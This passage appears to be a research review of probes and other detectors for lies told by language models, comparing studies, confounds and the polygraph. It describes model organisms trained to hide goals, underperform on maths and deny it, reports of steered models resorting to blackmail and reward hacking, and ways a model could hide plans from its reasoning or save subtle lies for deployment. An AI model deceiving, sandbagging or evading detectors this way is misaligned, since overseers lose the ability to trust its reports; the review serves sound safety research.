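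Inserting an answer that the model would not have generated cannot fully explain the drop in the other probes' scores. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this explanation by placing both answers after the assistant instruction. Most of the probes did better than with the persona instruction, and the index for the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991.

All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance on the compliance test. They tended to rate a false answer in the right brackets as more truthful than a true answer in the wrong brackets. The exception scored 0.956, but it is a poor lie detector. It ranked most of the original persona answers (an index of 0.196) and all the answers in the persona belief test backwards.

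Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training ties honesty to compliance. Developers train models to be honest, so a dishonest answer breaks a rule the model has learned, and a probe may detect the broken rule. Likelihood is another possible explanation, because a model seldom uses the wrong brackets. But the "Did you lie?" probe scored perfectly on the likelihood test and still failed this one, so likelihood alone cannot explain its failure.

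The failure on compliance is less general than the Llama results suggest. Seven of the nine earlier probe versions did worse than chance on Gemma 3, but only four did on Gemma 4. The same training method can therefore produce probes with different weaknesses in different models.

### A repaired probe and a remaining puzzle

Von Klinski and colleagues built the new probe themselves. They trained it on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, in both positive and negated form, and on questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, a model told to answer wrongly would have to say "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training examples include both "Yes" and "No", and "Yes" is labelled as honest although it disobeys the instruction. In these examples, the compliant and more likely answer is always false.

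This addition accounted for most of the difference. A nearly identical probe without it scored 0.885 on the personas with the same instruction and 0.105 on compliance, compared with 0.976 and 1.000 for the probe with it. The compliance result is unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training examples to break that link. The improvement on the personas is better evidence, because the training examples contained no personas.

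The new probe's average across the personas never fell below 0.900 on any of the three models, but it did worse on some personas than others. On Gemma 3, with the same instruction for both answers, its index for the *Harry Potter* wizard was only 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn so much about well-known fictional worlds that facts about those worlds become entangled with facts about the real one.

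There are probably other confounds that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the likelihood, belief and compliance tests. Its index on the persona answers was also 1.000 with their original instructions, but fell to 0.171 when both answers followed the persona instruction. None of the three confounds tested explains this drop.

### Whether a role-played falsehood is a lie

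Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant, even when the model is playing a character. They use this definition because a false claim can harm a user whether or not the model is role-playing.

Gupta and colleagues label falsehoods of this kind as honest because, in their view, a model that speaks as a medieval peasant at the user's request is not trying to mislead anyone. A probe that flagged every false statement a medieval character makes would do well in von Klinski and colleagues' tests and badly in Gupta and colleagues' tests. The two groups disagree about what a lie detector should detect, so better measurements cannot resolve the disagreement.

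The repaired probe's training labels depend only on whether an answer is factually correct. The probe may be useful for finding false statements that contradict the model's other statements, but its results do not show that it can distinguish a lie from fiction or detect an answer that misleads someone by leaving out an important fact.

### Why the wording of the instruction matters so much

Natarajan and colleagues tested which training choices most affect a probe's performance. They trained 2,000 probes on a small model, Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens used. The instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, while each of the other choices explained less than 3 percent. In the same analysis on Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0 percent.

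They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets:

| Probe | Average accuracy index |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all the datasets | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The largest improvement was on a dataset in which models lie under pressure about facts they know. The standard probe scored 0.374 there, and a probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. On a dataset where the prompt tells the model to lie, the standard probe already scored 0.984, and the best matched probe scored 0.985.

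The average of 0.797 is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues ran all the probes on each dataset and kept the best result. Some of the gain could be luck, and a user in practice would have to choose a probe in advance. The team's experiments with artificial data suggest that a matched probe often beats the standard one if the user already knows what kind of deception to expect.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent, which varies with the kind of deception. This is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out that the probes merely track the effects of certain words in the instructions, since such probes would also depend heavily on wording.

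Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore nearly always contain something that separates honest from deceptive responses within one dataset, but it is hard to find something that works across all of them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its probes transferred well between most kinds of true and false statement, but they failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on lies in settings that reverse the usual expectations about honesty.

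### "I do not know the answer"

Al Zami and colleagues studied lies in which a model denies knowing something, using Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and deceptive responses from several models. In one part of the collection, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they have answered correctly elsewhere. Of Llama 3.3 70B's 139 lies in that part, 125 are denials of knowledge, while most of its honest responses claim knowledge. Treating every denial as a lie, without looking at the model's activations, would give an accuracy index of 0.916.

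The researchers built detectors by asking Llama to play honest and deceptive characters and comparing the average activations. One detector, based on characters who conceal what they know, flagged 88 percent of the lies. But it also flagged 95 percent of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know the answer, so it was detecting denials.

Al Zami and colleagues then looked only at responses that consisted of "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were true. Their three main character-based detectors scored between 0.712 and 0.721, but some of the 1,000 detectors they tried with random weights scored 0.733 or more. The honest and dishonest denials answered different questions, so even random weights could pick up differences between the questions.

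A different detector did better. The researchers built it by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, inserting the same denial after each. Its index on the identical denials was 0.793 for Llama and 0.840 for another model, Mistral. It was only slightly better than random weights on a third model and no better on a fourth, although the fourth had just 34 lies to test.

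Like the concealed information test, this method looks for signs of knowledge rather than for lying. Al Zami and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it detects what a model knows. The questions that prompted the true and false denials may differ in other ways that the detector can pick up.

They also found that a detector can rank responses well and still fail at a fixed cutoff. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions had an index of 0.936 for the hazardous questions, but with a cutoff that flagged 1 percent of replies to ordinary instructions, it caught none of the 139 lies.

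### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Researchers often tell a model to lie to get examples with known labels, but the lies that matter most in normal use are those that nobody asked for. Polygraph researchers face a similar problem when they use instructed lies in a mock crime to predict how real suspects will react.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) directly compared instructed deception with spontaneous deception, which occurs without an instruction to deceive. In its scenarios, a user asks about embarrassing or damaging information that the model has. Most of the deceptive answers were instructed. For Llama 3.3 70B, only 122 of 2,928 were spontaneous.

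Their detector had an overall accuracy index of 0.98 for that model, but at the cutoff they used, it caught just 2 percent of the spontaneous lies. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it caught 9 percent. A detector that was perfect on the instructed lies and no better than guessing on the 122 spontaneous ones would still have an overall index of 0.98.

The researchers also compared each lie with a truthful answer from the same scenario. The chance that the lie scored higher was 53 to 72 percent for spontaneous deception, depending on the model and the training data, and 90 to 100 percent for instructed deception.

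Hollinsworth and colleagues do not regard this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle. Many relied on omissions or euphemisms, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. In one scenario, where a logistics system had let through shipments containing explosives, the "deceptive" answer admitted this in nearly the same words as the truthful one. Some of the missed lies may therefore not be clear examples of lying.

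Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found a much more favourable result with Llama 3.1 70B. The spontaneous cases gave the model a reason to deceive but did not instruct it to. On these cases, a probe trained only on instructed deception had an index of 0.918 and a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates with honest and deceptive responses) of 89 percent. A probe trained on spontaneous deception reached a balanced accuracy of 93 percent on spontaneous cases and 98 percent on instructed ones.

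Luikham also trained probes to distinguish invented claims from omissions. Probes trained on instructed deception transferred badly to spontaneous deception, correctly identifying only 16 percent of inventions and 39 percent of omissions. They classified nearly all the honest responses correctly but labeled most of the deceptive ones as honest or as the wrong type of deception.

The two studies used similar large models, so model size is unlikely to explain the conflict. Differences in their examples may explain more of it. Luikham used another language model to label and filter the spontaneous responses, which may have left clearer cases of deception than in Hollinsworth and colleagues' data. The probes also read different tokens, and Luikham reports the combination that worked best. Luikham tested only one model and did not establish that the scenarios were realistic.

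Testing each detector on the other study's responses would show whether the difference comes from the detectors or from the lies. So far, there is good evidence that instructed and spontaneous deception share some internal features, but no good evidence that a probe trained on one will reliably detect the other.

Applying a detector to a different dataset can also increase false alarms. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on one dataset and applied it to another, where it had to flag roughly half of the honest answers to catch 99 percent of the lies. A detector trained on the same kind of data as the test could catch all the lies with about 10 percent false positives.

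### Emotion-like patterns

Fear of being disbelieved is one of the main suspected confounds in the polygraph. Language models may have a loose counterpart in activation patterns that correspond to emotions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers strengthened such patterns in Anthropic's model Claude. Claude then resorted more often to blackmail and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The paper also reports similar patterns in two openly available models, where the patterns are arranged partly by how pleasant the emotion is.

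These results do not show that models feel anxiety or anything else, because a pattern can represent fear in a story, or influence what a model writes, without the model feeling anything.

No published study appears to have tested whether such patterns affect lie-detection probes. Gupta and colleagues name negative sentiment as a possible confound but do not isolate its effect. Researchers could test for an effect by strengthening a fear-related pattern while a model gives true answers, then checking whether the probe's score rises more than it does with a random pattern.

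## Whether a correlate of lying is enough to judge an AI's honesty

Whether it matters that a detector tracks a correlate of lying depends on how people want to use the detector. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, distinguish two uses, which they call the weak hope and the strong hope.

### Two hopes for a lie detector

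Under the weak hope, a detector is one of several tools for auditing a model, which means searching it for unwanted goals and behaviour. The detector can be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general, because auditors will follow up its warnings by other means. The argument for accepting this is that people ultimately want to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. Cooney and colleagues add that a model could probably have a harmful goal without being aware of it. Such a model could honestly deny having the goal, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag the denial, so auditors have to look for bad goals directly in any case.

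Under the strong hope, a detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is less than a 5 percent chance that the model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control. The argument for aiming this high is that the most dangerous models may need to keep their goal in mind across many conversations to follow a plan without getting caught. A single harmful action is hard to tell from a mistake that won't recur, but evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would be a reason to expect further attempts.

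A detector must be far more accurate to clear a model of lying than to justify investigating one. In an invented example, auditors think there is a 50 percent chance that a model is hiding a goal, and the model denies it. Their detector catches 31 percent of lies and falsely flags 1 percent of honest answers. Out of 1,000 such models, 500 are lying. The detector flags 155 of those and 5 of the honest ones, so a flagged model is 97 percent likely to be lying, which justifies an investigation. But 345 of the 840 models that pass, or 41 percent, are also lying. To reduce that to 5 percent, the detector would have to catch about 95 percent of lies.

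The example also assumes that the detector's error rates stay the same when auditors apply it to a new model. They may change if the detector tracks a correlate of lying. Under the weak hope, that change would lead to some wasted investigations and missed warnings, but under the strong hope, it would leave the claim about the model's beliefs unsupported.

### 31 models told to lie

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors:

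- **Reasoning judge:** Another AI model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the transcript and rates how confident it is that the model lied. The transcript includes the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.
- **Instruction-trained probe:** This is the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.
- **Did-You-Lie probe:** This new probe reads the model's activations as it answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether it has just lied.
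- **Unrelated questions:** A classifier looks at how the model answers 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie.

The first experiment used 31 openly available models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers asked trivia questions and kept those that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked each question with a prompt that encouraged honesty and with a prompt that induced a lie through pressure, role-play or a direct instruction. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

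Cooney and colleagues also rechecked a result from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had reported that their probe caught 96 percent of lies in a role-playing dataset, at a cutoff meant to flag 1 percent of ordinary replies. Their released code didn't set the cutoff the way their paper described. When it was set that way, the probe caught 73 percent.

### 13 models trained to lie

When a model lies on instruction, the instruction is in its input. The strong hope concerns models that acquired a hidden goal in training, so the researchers also made 13 "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. They started from two versions of Qwen and gave each organism one of seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations in answers about AI safety or underperforming on maths questions asked in English.

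To create an organism, the researchers gave the original model secret instructions describing the behaviour and collected its responses. Another AI model lightly edited these responses, and the researchers trained the Qwen model on them without the instructions. The organisms discuss the behaviour openly in their chain of thought but deny it in their replies. For example, one believes that every user is a woman, and it uses feminine forms when a user asks it to translate a first-person sentence into French. When the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, it reasons that it knows the answer but should deny it, and then replies that it has no information.

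To check that the organisms held these beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them. They also gave the gender and maths organisms new tasks in which the belief was relevant but nobody asked about it. The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60 percent of cases with the older Qwen version and 78 percent with the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of new maths questions.

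The three detectors that do not read the reasoning did much worse on these organisms than on models told to lie (a balanced accuracy of 0.5 is guessing):

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, told to lie | Median balanced accuracy, trained to lie | Accuracy index, told to lie | Accuracy index, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
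| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the cutoff, which the researchers set so that each detector would flag 1 percent of replies to ordinary requests. The instruction-trained probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times in four, but at that cutoff it was hardly better than guessing. A different cutoff would recover some of the loss, but an auditor would need known lies from a similar model to choose one.

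The researchers then gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret as an instruction instead of through training. The instruction-trained probe and the unrelated questions stayed at chance, so they fail on this kind of lie whether it comes from training or an instruction. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training the secret into the model had weakened the probe.

The reasoning judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms. This figure is inflated because the researchers included only lies that showed in the reasoning, which the judge reads, so the test excluded models that lied without writing anything about it. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods and that the weak hope remains plausible.

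### Larger probes on the same models

Newer probes have done considerably better on most of these organisms. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts. In nearly all of these, the text itself shows whether the model's statement is false. Their most flexible probe combines information from many tokens and six layers, whereas an ordinary linear probe uses one layer. They tested it on eight organisms that deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues.

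The probe's accuracy index was between 0.81 and 0.997 for seven of the eight organisms, but only 0.63 for the maths organism. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues suspect that the label is wrong in that case, because the model may not believe it has the goal when it denies it. The index rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. Their explanation is plausible, and they found some support for it with other tools for reading activations. But researchers could excuse almost any failure by doubting the label afterwards.

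These results make the strong hope look less remote than it did in June, with two qualifications. The researchers kept only lies that a monitor had flagged from the chain of thought, so the test has the same selection problem as before. They also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. This much simpler method did about as well as the probe, with a median index of 0.913 compared with 0.908.

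When its instructions describe the user as a business customer, the eighth organism steers questions about computer hardware towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. The probe caught 94 percent of these denials, with 2 percent false positives. When the instructions describe a free user, the model behaves normally and also denies having a hidden goal. The probe flagged 2 percent of those denials. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues suggest that in this role the model might be said to believe that it has no such goal. An auditor who tested it only as a free user would see few denials flagged and could wrongly conclude that it treats businesses normally too.

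### A lie, a reflex or a sincere error

All these figures depend on correct labels, and to label a false statement as a lie, researchers have to know what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this is the main obstacle to progress. They describe several ways in which an apparent lie can be something else.

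A model's false answer may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without planning to, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a response to the name, without aiming to make Alice believe something false. A poker player's bluff is different because it depends on what the player expects the opponent to think.

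A response that looks dishonest may be a performance. In one widely used test scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with what reads like a scene from a novel, including descriptions of the agent's posture and voice. The test would label this response dishonest. But when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked about its identity, it almost always dropped the character.

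A model's false statement may also be a sincere error, because a prompt can change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. They think the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake.

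Even a deliberately wrong answer may not be meant to deceive. In another scenario, a user asks a biology question, says a correct answer will help them build a biological weapon, and demands a single-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was trying to disrupt the plan. If a dataset recorded only the letter, this would count as deception.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Asking a model directly does not always help, because some models confess falsely. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, which many of the probe experiments used, 40 questions about each of four hidden behaviours it had never been trained to have, it confessed on 7 or 8 questions per behaviour. Two Qwen models confessed on at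 most one question per behaviour.

### The same trap as confessions

Polygraph researchers face a similar problem when they rely on confessions, which seldom reveal the liars who passed. Cooney and colleagues describe a similar circularity in testing models. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that some method can detect. The reasoning judge's result of 0.82 is the clearest example of this circularity.

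Smith and colleagues warn about a related error. If researchers label a response as deceptive only when the model's written reasoning shows the deception, they count every unwritten deception as honest. A detector that recognises only written-out scheming would then look perfect. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models but expect more capable ones to need less written reasoning, and some may learn to keep their plans out of it.

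AI researchers are still better placed than polygraph researchers. Cooney and colleagues know exactly which responses they discarded and why, while police files seldom record whether a failed test led to the confession. The bias also affects their probes less than their judge, because the probes do not read the evidence used to decide which lies to keep. But lies that show in the reasoning may be easier for a probe to detect than other lies, and nobody has measured how much easier.

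### Detectors that learn the type of lie

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, shows how uncertain labels and narrow training can combine. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. They asked each question neutrally to find out what the model believed, then again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, another AI model, GPT-5, decided whether the response was a lie, which changed about 25 percent of the labels.

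The researchers then trained Gemma 3 models to classify transcripts by whether the models had lied in them. These detectors are whole language models, not probes. On the types of lie in their training data, the accuracy index rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types it reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the same models without this training. Training on more types of lie did not help.

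The detectors transferred mostly between cases that were similar on the surface. Detectors trained on cases where a model falsely denied one ability could recognise a model that deliberately played bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help them detect lies told in role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of the "lies" were reflexes or changed beliefs, as Smith and colleagues had warned.

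A third possibility is that a model does not know why it gave an answer. In one experiment, researchers showed models examples in which a star marked the correct option, then starred a wrong one. The models sometimes chose the starred option and gave a plausible reason that did not mention the star. If the part of the process that writes the explanation has no access to the real cause, the model is inventing a reason rather than hiding the real one. If it were trained to report lies, the model would then have to report something it cannot find out, and it may learn to recognise the type of question instead.

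Not every method failed. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached an index of 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers simply asked it to judge the responses. However, some of the scenarios openly instructed the model being judged to lie, and any judge that can read those instructions can easily spot the lies.

### Deceiving with true statements

A perfect lie detector would still miss deception that doesn't involve lying. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, recalls a court hearing in which an examiner asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had any Swiss bank accounts. Bronston replied that his company once had one for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had personal accounts there.

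Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one, and one that was misleading without being false. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. After two worked examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer for 74 questions and Llama 3.1 8B for 67. Mistral 7B chose it for only 22, fewer than expected by chance.

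Berger then trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. One version learned from isolated statements and the other from statements that answered a question:

| Model | Probe trained on | False answers flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Isolated statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama | Dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral | Isolated statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
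| Mistral | Dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma | Isolated statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | Dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |

Training on dialogue narrowed the gap, and Berger suggests that these probes may pick up deceptiveness as well as falsehood. Many of the misleading answers, like the one about predators, do not answer the question, so a less encouraging explanation is that a probe trained on questions and answers detects this irrelevance. The Mistral probe flagged more misleading answers than false ones, which would be odd for a detector of falsehoods. Including honest but irrelevant answers in the test would help distinguish the two explanations.

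As a partial remedy, Smith and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions and applying a falsehood detector to the answers. The examiner could have asked Bronston whether he had ever had a personal account, and Bronston would have had to admit it, lie or refuse to answer. But an auditor has to suspect something before knowing what to ask.

### How far the polygraph comparison goes

Polygraph examiners and probe researchers both study lying by comparing two conditions that usually differ in other ways too. Both have had good results in one setting that did not carry over to another, and both struggle to label real lies. Smith and colleagues argue that whatever success interrogation has depends on a link between lying and stress, although a person can lie without stress. They say a detector for AI systems likewise needs something that happens consistently inside a model when it deceives,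 and they consider it an open question whether any such thing exists.

Researchers can test what caused a reading from an AI model by running it again with one factor changed and no memory of the first attempt, as Cooney and colleagues did with the gender secret. A polygraph examiner can't do this with a murder suspect, because the same person can't be questioned again without the crime. To establish what a model believes, von Klinski and colleagues had it answer each question five times as a neutral assistant before giving it a persona.

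Critics of the polygraph object that an innocent suspect can react like a guilty one. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues could test the equivalent objection to their probe because they had two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one has it. They removed the reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. The probe scores separated the false denials from the true ones with an index of 0.995. The two models were trained differently, so something other than the lie may have contributed, but the wording of the denial cannot explain the result.

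Researchers can also build a suspected confound into a test and vary it thousands of times. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained only on cases where the model's instructions prescribe the true answer. These probes cannot distinguish truth from obedience, and they scored near zero on cases where the model had to answer falsely. When the researchers mixed honest and deceptive cases and randomised the code in which the model answered, the probes reached an index of 1.000.

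A polygraph records sweat and blood pressure, which are several steps removed from a thought, while a probe reads the numbers from which the model computes its reply. Reading more of these numbers does not necessarily improve detection. Goyal, Cen and Ho found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that access to a single hidden layer gave auditors most of the benefit on types of lie that were in the training data. On types that were not, more access did not always help, although a larger probe helped.

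AI systems may in other ways be harder to test than people. Training a model against an imperfect detector can reward it for passing the detector instead of being honest. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) examines this risk. Cooney and colleagues also point out that a capable model might recognise an experiment on lie detectors, tell obvious lies during it and save subtler ones for real use. When they published, they knew of no study that had tested for this.
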